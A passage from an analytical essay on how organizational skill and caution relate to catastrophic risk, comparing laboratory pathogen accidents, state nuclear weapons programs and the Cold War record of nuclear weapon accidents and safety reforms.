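The same barriers can keep safe habits from spreading. One CDC laboratory gave another a written method without a clear understanding of which bacteria it would kill. The missing knowledge was not tacit, since other scientists had published it. If an essential warning can be lost between two laboratories in the same agency, a distant laboratory that copies a dangerous technique may well miss the precautions that go with it.

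### Error, reach and harm

The four organizations differ in what went wrong, in how dangerous their material was and in how much harm followed.

| Case | Known error | Reach | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, anthrax | Method not tested on anthrax | Possibly live anthrax in lower-containment laboratories | No illness |
| CDC, influenza | Hurried work that mixed two viruses | Deadly H5N1, always in high containment | None known |
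| Beijing institute | Untested method of killing the virus | A contagious virus in an ordinary laboratory | 11 people infected, one dead |
| Sverdlovsk | Unknown | Airborne anthrax that could kill across a city | At least 66 dead |
| Aum, biological | Repeated failures | No usable weapon | No known deaths |
| Aum, chemical | Equipment that contaminated its operators | A working nerve agent | 20 dead and over 5,500 injured, in deliberate attacks |

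Harm does not rise or fall steadily with skill in these cases. Aum's biological program, the least capable effort, killed no one as far as is known, and CDC's accidents killed no one either. The most accidental deaths came from the Soviet program, which could handle deadly material but gave the people downwind no protection or warning. The resemblance to the danger of middling skill described in *Safety Not Guaranteed* deserves little weight, because the Soviet program was advanced for its time and may have lacked caution more than competence.

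The CDC influenza accident also shows one way a capable organization can limit harm. The scientist's error went unnoticed for four months, but every laboratory that handled the sample had strict containment, so no one was infected. The anthrax laboratory had equally good facilities, but lost their protection as soon as its staff mistakenly declared the samples safe.

The four cases can disprove sweeping claims, such as that expert laboratories don't make elementary mistakes or that a badly run group cannot kill, but they don't show how often such mistakes or deaths occur. CDC's laboratories may have handled dangerous samples thousands of times without trouble, and there is no public record of how much work Compound 19, the Sverdlovsk facility, had done safely before 1979.

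### The accidents no one investigated

An investigation can begin only after someone notices that something is wrong. CDC discovered its anthrax error because of a problem with a door, and its influenza error because chickens died in another laboratory. In Beijing, the two February infections were discovered only because later ones spread to a hospital. At Sverdlovsk, dozens of people died within weeks. Every comparison of this kind therefore leaves out accidents that no one noticed or that a secretive organization hid.

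Regulators can miss many incidents even in a closely regulated system. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined incidents from 2003 to 2015 in which laboratories wrongly believed they had killed a pathogen. The Federal Select Agent Program knew of 10, and GAO found 11 more. According to GAO, the true total is unknown, partly because the program's reporting forms did not ask laboratories to identify such incidents.

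In one of these failures, a US Defense Department laboratory spent 12 years sending out anthrax samples that it wrongly believed were dead. Live bacteria reached 194 laboratories, more than half of which received them secondhand. Until 2015, comparing laboratories by their known accidents would have overestimated this one's competence.

Secrecy also affects which kinds of accident become known. Suppose an open laboratory and a secret one each have 100 accidents, one of them deadly. The open laboratory reports all 100, while the secret one can hide all but the deadly one. The open laboratory would then seem accident-prone but fairly harmless, while the secret one would seem to have very few accidents but a much higher chance that each one kills someone. This may partly explain why the accident records of the CDC and the Soviet program differ, but the size of the effect is unknown.

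The list of known bioweapons programs has a similar bias. Aum's biological work became widely known because the sect also carried out chemical attacks, and the Soviet program drew attention partly because of Sverdlovsk. A small group that tried, failed and gave up would probably leave no trace, and a skilled state program that never had a visible accident might not either. Historians therefore cannot study the full range of failures or successes.

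Even thorough investigators have trouble showing that the faults they find caused the accident. CDC blamed the lack of an approved study plan, and the Beijing investigators blamed an untested method. Judging how much these faults matter would require counting the laboratories that had the same faults but no accident. GAO found that federal guidance on testing such methods was limited and that laboratories applied differing levels of rigor. Many laboratories may have been doing much the same thing as those in Atlanta and Beijing, but avoided an accident by luck or missed a failure because no one checked the plates.

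## Which nuclear weapons programs succeeded, and how fast

Nuclear weapons programs are harder to hide than bioweapons programs. They need reactors or large enrichment plants, and the successful ones usually end in a test explosion that other countries can detect, so historians have a better list of the attempts. *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (Hymans, 2012) compares 17 "dedicated" projects, in which a country's leaders had decided to build a bomb, not just explore the idea. It counts a project as successful once it has tested a nuclear weapon or, in a few cases, put untested weapons into service.

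| Result | Projects, with starting year and years taken |
|---|---|
| Begun before 1970, succeeded | United States (1942, 3), Soviet Union (1945, 4), Britain (1946, 6), France (1954, 6), China (1955, 9), Israel (1958, 15), India (1964, 10) |
| Begun since 1970, succeeded | Pakistan (1972, 18), South Africa (1974, 5), North Korea (1980, 29) |
| Begun since 1970, abandoned | Libya (1970, 33), South Korea (1970, 8), Yugoslavia (1974, 13), Brazil (1978, 12), Iraq (1982, 9), Syria (2001, 6) |
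| Unresolved in 2012 | Iran (1985) |

All seven nuclear weapons projects begun before 1970 succeeded. Hymans says they took about seven years on average, though the dates in his chart give 7.6. Only three of the ten projects begun since then have succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. If the ten successes had fallen at random among the 17 projects, the chance of all seven early ones succeeding would be less than 1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The later average is less reliable because it rests on three countries, and without North Korea it drops to 11.5 years.

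Most experts had expected the opposite. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little difficulty making nuclear bombs. Later projects could draw on decades of published physics, and most of the countries involved had already run a research reactor for years.

Some of the abandoned projects might have worked with more time. Five of the six lasted between 6 and 13 years, and Pakistan and North Korea, which eventually built bombs, did not have one after 13 years either. The record is therefore better evidence that later projects were slow than that they could not have succeeded.

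### Political interference

In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans blames the slowdown on bad management. He argues that scientists and engineers in the American, Soviet, British and French projects largely controlled their own work and could base technical decisions on evidence instead of political orders. He adds that national pride motivated them to work hard.

Hymans traces this autonomy to a country's institutions, using terms from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, established rules and norms discourage a leader from overruling technical staff. In a "neopatrimonial" state, one man holds power and officials expect him to interfere. He tends to promote flatterers over experts, and the experts lose their commitment to the project. The more he wants a bomb, the more he is likely to meddle, which can slow the work.

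Such a leader may also be unable to tell a good scientist from a bad one. Argentina's president Juan Perón put an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, in charge of a secret laboratory and then announced that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion. Richter had misread his experiment. Perón lost the support of Argentina's other scientists by backing him.

Hymans finds that lack of money does not explain the failures. When they started their projects, the countries that failed had considerably higher average income per person than those that succeeded. Part of that gap may exist because the failures came later, when the world was richer. Income is also a poor measure of skill in an oil exporter such as Libya. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to argue that the failed projects could not afford a bomb.

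### China, the apparent exception

China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, nine years after starting its program and three years ahead of its own target. Hymans's theory seems to predict that the program would fail, because China was then poor, isolated and under the personal rule of Mao Zedong.

Hymans gives much of the credit to the project's manager, General Nie Rongzhen, who valued expertise above political loyalty and protected his scientists from interference. Two years after the test, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution. The authorities sent leading scientists to work on pig farms, and China's nuclear submarine project suffered badly. Hymans argues that if Nie had been merely competent, the bomb would not have been ready before the Cultural Revolution, and the project would probably have suffered as the submarine project did.

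China also had a great deal of help. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* notes that the Soviet Union supplied a reactor and plans for a uranium plant and trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers before withdrawing its experts in 1960. The Chinese effort involved several hundred thousand people.

Critics say the theory does not easily explain China's success. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a debate on Hymans's book, Gaurav Kampani points out that politicians interfered more in Mao's bomb project than in Iraq's, yet China's succeeded. Matthew Fuhrmann adds that the Soviet Union was also neopatrimonial when it built its first bomb, and that its program was the second fastest of all. Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies that an exceptional person can overcome, and that Mao's faction was competing with one that favored more orderly government.

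This is a reasonable account of what happened, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction. A foreign government trying to forecast China's progress in 1958 would have needed to know how well one general was managing a secret project.

### Iraq's billion dollars

In 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished reactor at Osirak in Iraq. Hymans argues that the reactor posed no real threat and that the attack prompted Iraq's secret weapons project, because angry scientists responded eagerly when Saddam Hussein ordered a bomb. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led the project, told UN inspectors much the same, according to an article published by the Middle East Policy Council, though he had an obvious interest in blaming Israel. MacKenzie dates the program to the mid-1970s and thinks the raid slowed it by destroying a likely source of plutonium. Iraq then had to concentrate on enriching uranium, which most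 experts consider harder. The raid may have strengthened Iraq's determination to build a bomb while also making it harder to build one.

Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars on the project over nearly a decade. In that time, Hymans reports, it produced tiny amounts of enriched uranium and none of the highly enriched uranium it needed for a bomb. Robert Kelley, a former inspector for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), called the project "a spectacular failure". The Middle East Policy Council article puts the cost at five to ten billion dollars and the staff at 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, which would make the performance even worse.

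Scholars agree less about who was responsible. Hymans emphasizes the regime's distrust and bullying, especially after Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took control in 1987. Kampani objects that Saddam had largely left the scientists alone for the previous six years and they had still achieved little. He blames Jafar, who stopped teams from sharing information and insisted on an unproven technique. He also cites Iraq's weak industry and shortage of skilled staff. Hymans replies that the scientists always worked under threat. Jafar had spent 20 months in prison for "political crimes".

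Kampani also notes that the same Iraqi regime succeeded in making ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons. The limits of an organization's competence depend on the task, and Iraq could still do harm even though it failed to build a nuclear weapon.

### How close Iraq came

Many experts thought Iraq was much closer to a bomb than Hymans does. Gary Milhollin's *Building Saddam Hussein's Bomb* (The New York Times Magazine, 1992) reported a UN estimate that Iraq was 18 to 24 months from a bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. The Middle East Policy Council article cites inspectors who thought Iraq's main enrichment program was 18 to 30 months from producing enough material for one to three bombs.

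Iraq also tried a shortcut. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it began a crash program to make one bomb from highly enriched uranium that France and Russia had supplied as reactor fuel. American intelligence had estimated that a country with such material could build a device in six months to a year, but Hymans says the program ran into technical problems and made almost no progress. Washington dismissed the IAEA's lower estimate of Iraq's overall progress as complacent, but Hymans thinks even that estimate was too high.

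The war ended the project before these estimates could be tested. They differ partly because the shorter ones gave weight to the equipment, plans and materials that inspectors found, while Hymans looked at what the project had produced. Milhollin himself wrote that Iraq never got close to making enough uranium for a bomb. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) suggests that intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq because they did not understand how skilled its engineers were.

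### An unstable design

Iraq's engineers had also been designing the bomb itself. Milhollin reports that UN inspectors judged the design "highly unstable". One inspector told him that a rifle bullet could set the bomb off, and that he would not want to be nearby "if it fell off the edge of this desk".

According to MacKenzie, the engineers wanted a weapon small enough for a missile but doubted they could make one work properly, so they accepted a much thinner margin against accidental explosion than Western experts thought wise. Their lack of skill worsened this tradeoff between safety and performance, since a better team could have met the same size limits with less danger.

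The evidence is limited because the bomb existed only on paper and Iraq had not settled on a final design. An American weapons designer quoted by MacKenzie called the Iraqi designs primitive but said that each improved on the last, so a finished weapon might have been safer. The most vivid judgments come from unnamed inspectors in an article in favor of tougher inspections and export controls. MacKenzie repeats one of their remarks, so his book does not independently confirm it. Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear accidents, later used the design to argue that new nuclear states would be prone to accidents.

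If the inspectors were right, Iraq's incompetence kept it from getting a bomb but would also have made any bomb it built more dangerous. Suppose an unskilled state has a 30% chance of finishing a weapon, the success rate of the ten later projects, while a skilled state is certain to finish. If each would build the same number of weapons, the unskilled state poses the greater risk of accidental explosion only if its weapons are more than 3.3 times as likely to go off by accident. The ratio could easily be higher than that for a bomb that might explode when dropped. Buying the uranium it could not make would raise the unskilled state's chance of finishing without making its weapons safer.

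### Libya

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer compared Iraq's and Libya's nuclear weapons programs in her book *Unclear Physics*, using archives and interviews with scientists and officials. According to a Wilson Center summary of one of her talks, Iraq almost built a bomb, while Libya "did not come close". She argues that state capacity, roughly a government's ability to carry out its plans, was crucial in both cases.

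Asmussen notes in *Unclear Physics*, a Norwegian review of the book, that both programs were well financed and had foreign assistance, including from the IAEA. But Libya had far less to build on. According to The New York Review of Books, it started with almost nothing and used its oil wealth to buy what it needed. Like Aum Shinrikyo, it could keep failing as long as its leader was willing to pay, and it did so for 33 years.

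Some failed nuclear programs were more dangerous than others because they came closer to succeeding. Hymans's chart lists both Libya and Iraq as failures, but Libya seems to have stayed well short of a weapon, whereas Iraq may have been a few years away from one, with an unsafe design.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* cites research finding that "personalist" dictators, who dominate decisions at the expense of state institutions, are more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons but less likely to get them. Those who succeed can become increasingly dangerous and unrestrained. Incompetence therefore seems to stop many of the least cautious leaders, but it offers little protection against the few who succeed.

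### Other explanations for the slowdown

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and accept inspections, came into force in 1970, just when the success rate fell. Hymans replies that the treaty may explain why most countries never tried, but his question is why those that tried did so badly. He adds that inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, when the IAEA learned of Iraq's huge project only because of the Gulf War.

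Iraq's purchases support him on export controls. According to Milhollin, the US Commerce Department licensed more than $1.5 billion of sensitive exports to Iraq in the five years before the war, and German companies supplied even more of its weapons machinery. But controls did stop some purchases of precision equipment. The treaty may also have slowed projects indirectly by pushing them into the kind of secrecy that hampered bioweapons programs. If so, treaties and bad management are not fully separate explanations.

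Military force affected at least two of the six abandoned projects. War ended Iraq's project in 1991, and an Israeli air strike hit a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007. Hymans argues that Saddam had already given up on his scientists, since he invaded Kuwait without waiting for a bomb. That may be true, but neither case reliably shows what the country could have achieved if left alone.

Hymans also considers whether later projects chose a harder technology. A bomb can use either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and many experts think uranium is harder. The United States completed both at almost the same time. Of the other successful countries, six first succeeded with plutonium and three with uranium: China and Pakistan, which were among the poorest, and South Africa, whose project was the fastest of the later ones. The choice of material therefore explains little of the slowdown.

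Fuhrmann thinks Hymans is too quick to dismiss the strength of leaders' motives. The United States was fighting a world war when it quickly built its bomb, while Brazil's need for one declined as its region became safer. Hymans answers that he included only countries that had committed to building a bomb. He also points out that France built its bomb in less than six years even though several of its prime ministers tried to bury the decision to do so.

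The reviewers agree that the slowdown is real but disagree about its cause. Fuhrmann says the case studies show that management matters, but not how much it matters compared with other factors. On the index of government capacity that Hymans uses, the United States scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel, yet it was the fastest. Hymans accepts that the index is crude and the field needs better measures. With only 17 projects and at least five plausible explanations, statistics are unlikely to settle the cause.

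### Skills that a blueprint leaves out

Even a well-managed project needs tacit knowledge. The sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), compare it to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain. They argue that a new nuclear program has to recreate much of this knowledge, even with another country's plans.

The founders of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs, badly underestimated the practical work. MacKenzie reports that the first plans, made in 1942, provided for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later the technical staff had grown to about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected.

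Copying was also slow. A spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb, but Soviet scientists needed four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the original project had taken. Britain had more than 20 people who had worked at Los Alamos and still took at least five years. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and then spent several years learning to build it.

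American weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook and found that he couldn't. Some designers had a motive to stress this tacit knowledge, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests and said that testing preserved it. But colleagues who supported a ban also thought it was important.

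This evidence cannot show exactly how much the need for tacit knowledge slows a program. Most countries had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium while they were designing a bomb, so the total time is a poor measure of how long the design took. MacKenzie also found no country outside the United States whose first test had failed, which suggests that new teams can acquire the necessary skill. North Korea's first test did fail in 2006, after his book appeared.

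An American experiment in the 1960s also points to limits on the argument. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how a weapons laboratory recruited three young physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a design, but they did not have to make the material or build the bomb, and much of the tacit skill lies in those steps. Mackenzie and Spinardi themselves do not rule out that a group taking shortcuts could assemble a crude weapon fairly quickly.

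Dennis, writing in the CIA's journal, concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a nuclear weapons program. He expects the program to fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. Such a program would resemble the slow developer in the earlier example.

### Buying what a state cannot build

The network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan showed that a state could acquire much of a nuclear capability that it could not develop itself. Khan learned about uranium enrichment while working in the Netherlands for the European consortium Urenco, and used stolen information to advance Pakistan's program. He later sold equipment and plans abroad. After decades of almost no progress, Libya bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale enrichment plant and received blueprints for a bomb.

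Libya could buy more nuclear capability than its own research suggested, but its engineers could not make the equipment work. When Libya gave up the program in 2003, IAEA inspectors found much of the equipment still in its original packing crates. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used a full set of bomb-making equipment, and says the country would have depended on its supplier for every skill it lacked.

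Libya is therefore only a partial counterexample to the argument about tacit knowledge. It might have done better with more time or with foreign engineers to run the plant. Hymans argues that foreign help greatly speeds up well-managed projects but does much less for badly managed ones. Khan's network left Libya with unopened crates, but it also supplied Iran, which learned to run its enrichment machines and eventually built up a large stock of uranium.

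A country that buys machinery still needs skilled people to operate it, whereas buying weapons-grade uranium would let it skip enrichment, the step at which Iraq failed. The country could then reach the point of assembling a bomb without the experience it would have gained by enriching uranium itself.

### Iran and North Korea since 2012

Hymans dates North Korea's success to 2009 because he considers its first test, in 2006, a failure. Counting the 2006 test would cut the country's time from 29 years to 26 and barely change the average. In 2013 Kampani still described North Korea as hugely unsuccessful at building reliable warheads and long-range missiles. Despite its slow start, the country had carried out six nuclear tests by the end of 2017, the last many times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

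Iran is harder to classify. It says its nuclear program is peaceful, but the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organized weapons program until 2003, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). On that view, Iran could count as a project abandoned after 18 years. If the project never ended, it has lasted 41 years without producing a bomb. If it succeeded today, the average time to success for projects begun since 1970 would rise from about 17 years to about 23. Hymans's finding about speed would still hold, but four of the ten projects would have succeeded.

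Iran has made far more progress than Iraq or Libya did. PBS reports that it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade and enough for as many as ten bombs. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging its known enrichment plants. The uranium probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

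Hymans warned in 2013 that an attack would unite Iran's scientists behind the bomb and could speed up the program. Iran has not built a bomb so far, but outsiders can see little of what it is doing. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026. After three months of war, the IAEA made no major changes to its assessment of the program (The Algemeiner, *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*, 2026).

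In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the sites bombed in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They also had not visited another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that Iran had declared in 2025. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the IAEA does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran may now resemble the developer in the earlier example that stalled partway through the dangerous stretch. As long as the uranium remains, there will be a risk of theft, diversion or another war, even if Iran's scientists make no further progress.

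## Accidents in experienced and new nuclear states

A country that builds nuclear weapons has to store, move and guard them for decades. Political scientists disagree about whether new nuclear states will manage this as well as the older ones have. In the best-known debate, Kenneth Waltz argued that they would, and Scott Sagan argued that they would have more accidents.

### Incentives and organizations

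In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) argued that a state did not need to be rich, stable or democratic to look after its nuclear weapons, because the risk of nuclear retaliation for an accidental launch gave any state a reason to be careful. He pointed to Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, whom many people considered irrational but who became cautious when punishment threatened their hold on power. He also expected that many of the weakest governments would not seek nuclear weapons, because a program is expensive and brings benefits only in the long run, while leaders who may soon lose power have more urgent problems. But he accepted that a state could begin a program in stable times and finish it during turmoil.

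Sagan and Waltz later set out their cases in a book also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. In it, Waltz argues that the United States, the Soviet Union and China all coped when their relations were at their worst and their nuclear forces were at their crudest and presumably hardest to control. He sees no reason why new nuclear states should find it harder.

Sagan replies that Waltz confuses what states should do with what they will do. Governments leave their weapons to large military organizations, which follow routines and contain groups with their own aims. For example, a commander may want a bigger budget, and an operator may want to avoid blame. The people who handle the weapons therefore do not reliably act on the state's interest in safety.

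Waltz's argument is about caution. Sagan doubts that a large organization can do everything its leaders intend, which is a point about competence. He also argues that caution varies within an organization. For example, a president may be terrified of an accident while a missile crew cares more about being ready to fire.

### Five reasons to expect more accidents

Sagan gives five reasons to expect new nuclear states to have more accidents than the old ones did. The reason most directly tied to limited skill is that some new states lack the money and organization to produce good safety devices, as the unstable Iraqi bomb design suggests.

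Secrecy is another risk factor. Most new nuclear states developed their weapons covertly to avoid diplomatic trouble. Secrecy limits outside monitoring and public debate, and it rules out full-scale tests, which help engineers develop safer designs. When South African engineers examined their country's first, untested device, they concluded that it could not meet the safety standards they were then developing. Able engineers may produce an unsafe weapon if secrecy keeps them from learning how to make it safe.

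New nuclear rivals also have less time to check a warning. In the bomber era, the United States and the Soviet Union had many hours. Missiles cut this to about 30 minutes in the 1960s, and missile submarines cut it to less than 10 in the 1970s, by which time both countries had years of experience. India and Pakistan had very little time from the start, mainly because they share a border, though poor warning equipment would make this worse.

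A leader who fears that an enemy's first strike will kill him may let junior officers decide when to launch. During the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein gave officers control of 25 missiles with biological warheads and 50 chemical warheads. He ordered them to fire at Israel if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. In January 1991 American bombs set off such a large explosion at an Iraqi ammunition bunker that the Soviet and Israeli governments contacted Washington about it. An Iraqi officer could have mistaken a similar blast near Baghdad for a nuclear attack and launched his missiles. Skilled states have also delegated launch authority in response to danger. In 1959 President Eisenhower agreed that senior commanders could use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him.

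Sagan's last reason is domestic unrest. He worries more about accidents, such as one caused by a gunfight at a weapons base, than about Waltz's question of whom the factions in a civil war would aim nuclear weapons at. His most striking example is Nie Rongzhen, the general who had protected China's bomb project from political interference. In October 1966, during the Cultural Revolution, Nie launched a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead 800 kilometers across China. Nie was an excellent manager and apparently knew the risks, but he thought the program needed a public success to protect it from the radicals.

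Poor safety devices in new nuclear states mainly reflect a lack of skill, but short warning times, delegated authority and unrest would endanger an expert organization too. Secrecy does harm partly by preventing an organization from becoming expert. Even if Sagan is right that new nuclear states are more dangerous, incompetence may not be the main cause, and training may not remove most of the danger.

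### Normal accidents and high reliability

Sagan's view builds on the book *Normal Accidents*, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily understand, so small failures can combine unexpectedly. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that events follow one another quickly and with little slack, so failures can spread before anyone can step in.

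A rival group of scholars, the high reliability school, thinks a well-run organization can avoid serious accidents almost entirely. Sagan, a critic of the school, says it relies on three strategies: adding backup devices, learning by trial and error, and training staff in a strict culture of reliability.

Both theories predict that a careless, untrained operator will have accidents, but they differ on a highly skilled one. On the high reliability view, a skilled operator should have very few accidents, and fewer still as it learns. On Perrow's view, skill prevents ordinary mistakes but not accidents that come from the structure of the system. Backup devices may even add to these accidents, because each device makes the system more complicated.

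Sagan is more pessimistic than Perrow because he thinks organizations are also bad at learning. Leaders tend to blame operators, since firing someone is usually cheaper than changing a dangerous procedure. Operators know this, so they hide their mistakes. Sagan considers the United States a hard test of his view because it has a highly professional military under strong civilian control.

### Goldsboro, 1961

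In the early American bombs, the nuclear material stayed outside the weapon until shortly before use. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* lists five accidents with American nuclear weapons in 1950 and more than 30 accidents and incidents from 1951 to 1960. He says the early accidents carried no risk of a nuclear explosion because the material was separate. In the late 1950s, designers began sealing it inside the weapon. These more advanced "sealed-pit" bombs were quicker to use and safer for the people who handled them, but the design removed the simplest protection against an accidental nuclear explosion and left only switches and similar devices to prevent one.

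On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two sealed-pit hydrogen bombs, each with a power of 4 megatons, equal to 4 million tons of TNT (National Security Archive, 2022). According to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), the breakup pulled out pins that a crew would normally have removed on purpose, and both bombs began their arming sequence. The first bomb's parachute opened and the sequence continued, but a switch in the "safe" position prevented an explosion. The second bomb fell without a parachute and did not get as far in the sequence. The impact with the ground turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts.

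Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs safety systems for American nuclear weapons, reviewed the accident in 1969 and noted that three of the first bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed. The fourth, a switch, was not very dependable. Weaver reports several cases in which shorted wires or human error had turned on such switches in flight.

One of the four safety devices held, so a supporter of the high reliability school could say that the backups worked. But safety devices provide much less protection if one event can defeat several of them. Suppose that each of four devices has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a crash. If they fail independently, all four will fail in 1 crash in 100 million. If the first three always fail together, that rises to 1 in 10,000.

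In 1958 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental explosion a "negligible factor", partly because a sealed-pit weapon had four separate controls. Engineers were less confident. A 1959 Sandia study described safety as "a matter of playing percentages", because the military wanted its weapons ready for use.

### Thule, 1968

Sagan's best example of a backup that created a new danger comes from Thule, a base in Greenland with radars for detecting Soviet missiles. If the radar signal stopped, commanders would not know whether the equipment had broken down or the Soviet Union had destroyed it. The air defense command installed sensors at Thule to detect a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, wanted its own information, so it also kept a B-52 circling over the base. The plane carried hydrogen bombs because it was part of the bomber force that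 the United States kept in the air at all times. According to Sagan, no one at headquarters considered that the plane might crash and its bombs explode, which would have looked like a Soviet attack on the base.

In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons crashed about seven miles from the Thule runway. Fire destroyed the weapons without a nuclear explosion, and workers removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water. The United States ended its airborne alert the next day. Arms Control Wonk (2013) notes that this was seven years after the Goldsboro accident. The Strategic Air Command still planned to send nuclear-armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

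The case supports Perrow's theory, since a sensible precaution interacted with the rest of the system in a way that nobody foresaw. But a more thoughtful organization might have noticed that the bomber did not need to carry hydrogen bombs to see whether the base was still there. The theory is hard to test because people can blame almost any accident on either the system's complexity or someone's failure to think hard enough.

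### October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. On October 26, officers launched the tenth missile over the Pacific in a test scheduled before the crisis. No one had thought about what the Soviet Union might conclude if it knew of the warheads and then saw a launch from the same base.

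Two days later, the air defense command received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had put a training tape simulating an attack into a live warning system, and officers discovered the mistake only when no explosion occurred in Tampa. The United States had hurriedly set up the system to watch Cuba.

Officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own. This seriously violated safety rules, and someone later altered the evidence to hide it from senior commanders. The officers' technical skill increased the danger, because they lacked caution and knew the missiles well enough to get around the safeguards.

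Sagan finds that the military changed none of the procedures involved and repeated many of the dangerous operations during an alert in 1973. This is strong evidence that skilled organizations do not automatically learn from their mistakes, but weaker evidence of how close the world came to war. No one fired in response to the Tampa report, and the available account does not show whether this was because of luck, good judgment or other information.

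### The safety reforms that waited

For years, the American military lacked a clear standard for how safe a nuclear weapon should be. According to Weaver, an early Defense Department study assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limiting the chance of an accidental atomic bomb explosion to 1 in 125 per year, or about 8% per decade.

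In March 1968, two months after the Thule crash, Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official, set a much stricter standard. A weapon could have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding by accident during its lifetime under normal conditions, and no more than one in a million in any crash, fire or other accident.

Past accidents could not show whether a weapon met this standard. If 100 weapons had been in accidents and none had exploded, the chance of an explosion per accident could still have been as high as 3%. Showing that the chance was no more than one in a million would have required about 3 million accidents without an explosion.

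Sandia's engineers therefore studied how each part behaved when they burned or crushed it. They were shocked to find that circuit boards melted and made new connections, and that impacts forced switches closed. Even the best weapons laboratories had misunderstood their own equipment. Within about two years, the engineers had developed a new approach based on three principles. Barriers isolate the parts that can set off an explosion from stray electricity. The arming signal must be one that an accident is very unlikely to produce. In a severe accident, parts that are essential to an explosion break before the barriers do.

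By the early 1970s, the United States knew how to make its weapons much safer. In 1974, Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler wrote to the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed to be modified or retired. The National Security Archive reports that officials mostly delayed. When Sandia's staff showed them burned circuit boards, some became angry and took the presentation as an attack on how they managed the stockpile.

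In the mid-1970s, a safety review of the whole stockpile could not establish how unsafe some of the weapons were. Senior officials reasoned that because no weapon had exploded accidentally, they could commission more studies and wait for newer designs. In 1979 the Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle, but four weapons that needed urgent attention were still a concern in a 1987 study. Another weapon, a warhead on short-range missiles, stayed on bombers ready for immediate takeoff until 1990. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned that practice in peacetime after Senator John Glenn took an interest and *The Washington Post* reported the problem.

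The military had a legitimate reason to resist safety devices. A nuclear weapon should always work when a president orders its use and never explode otherwise, and any device that prevents an accident might also prevent a deliberate launch. Pride also played a part. When Sandia called a safety device a "goofproofer", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, adds that Pentagon officials changed jobs often, while Sandia's engineers could expect to answer for their weapons throughout their careers.

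Stevens led much of the safety work, so his history mainly gives the engineers' side. Even so, the dates show that a lack of technical skill was not the main obstacle after the early 1970s. More training would have done little for officials who already had the engineers' findings and acted only under pressure from a senator and a newspaper.

The American record eventually improved. Weaver dates the most recent nuclear weapon accident to 1980, when a repairman at a missile silo in Arkansas dropped a heavy socket. It punctured a fuel tank, and the explosion killed one person. The improvement came partly from better designs, but also from the military's decision to stop flying armed bombers around the clock, which left fewer chances for an accident. Serious mistakes continued. In 2007 the Air Force accidentally flew six nuclear-armed missiles to another base, where they sat unguarded for hours.

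### Castle Bravo, 1954

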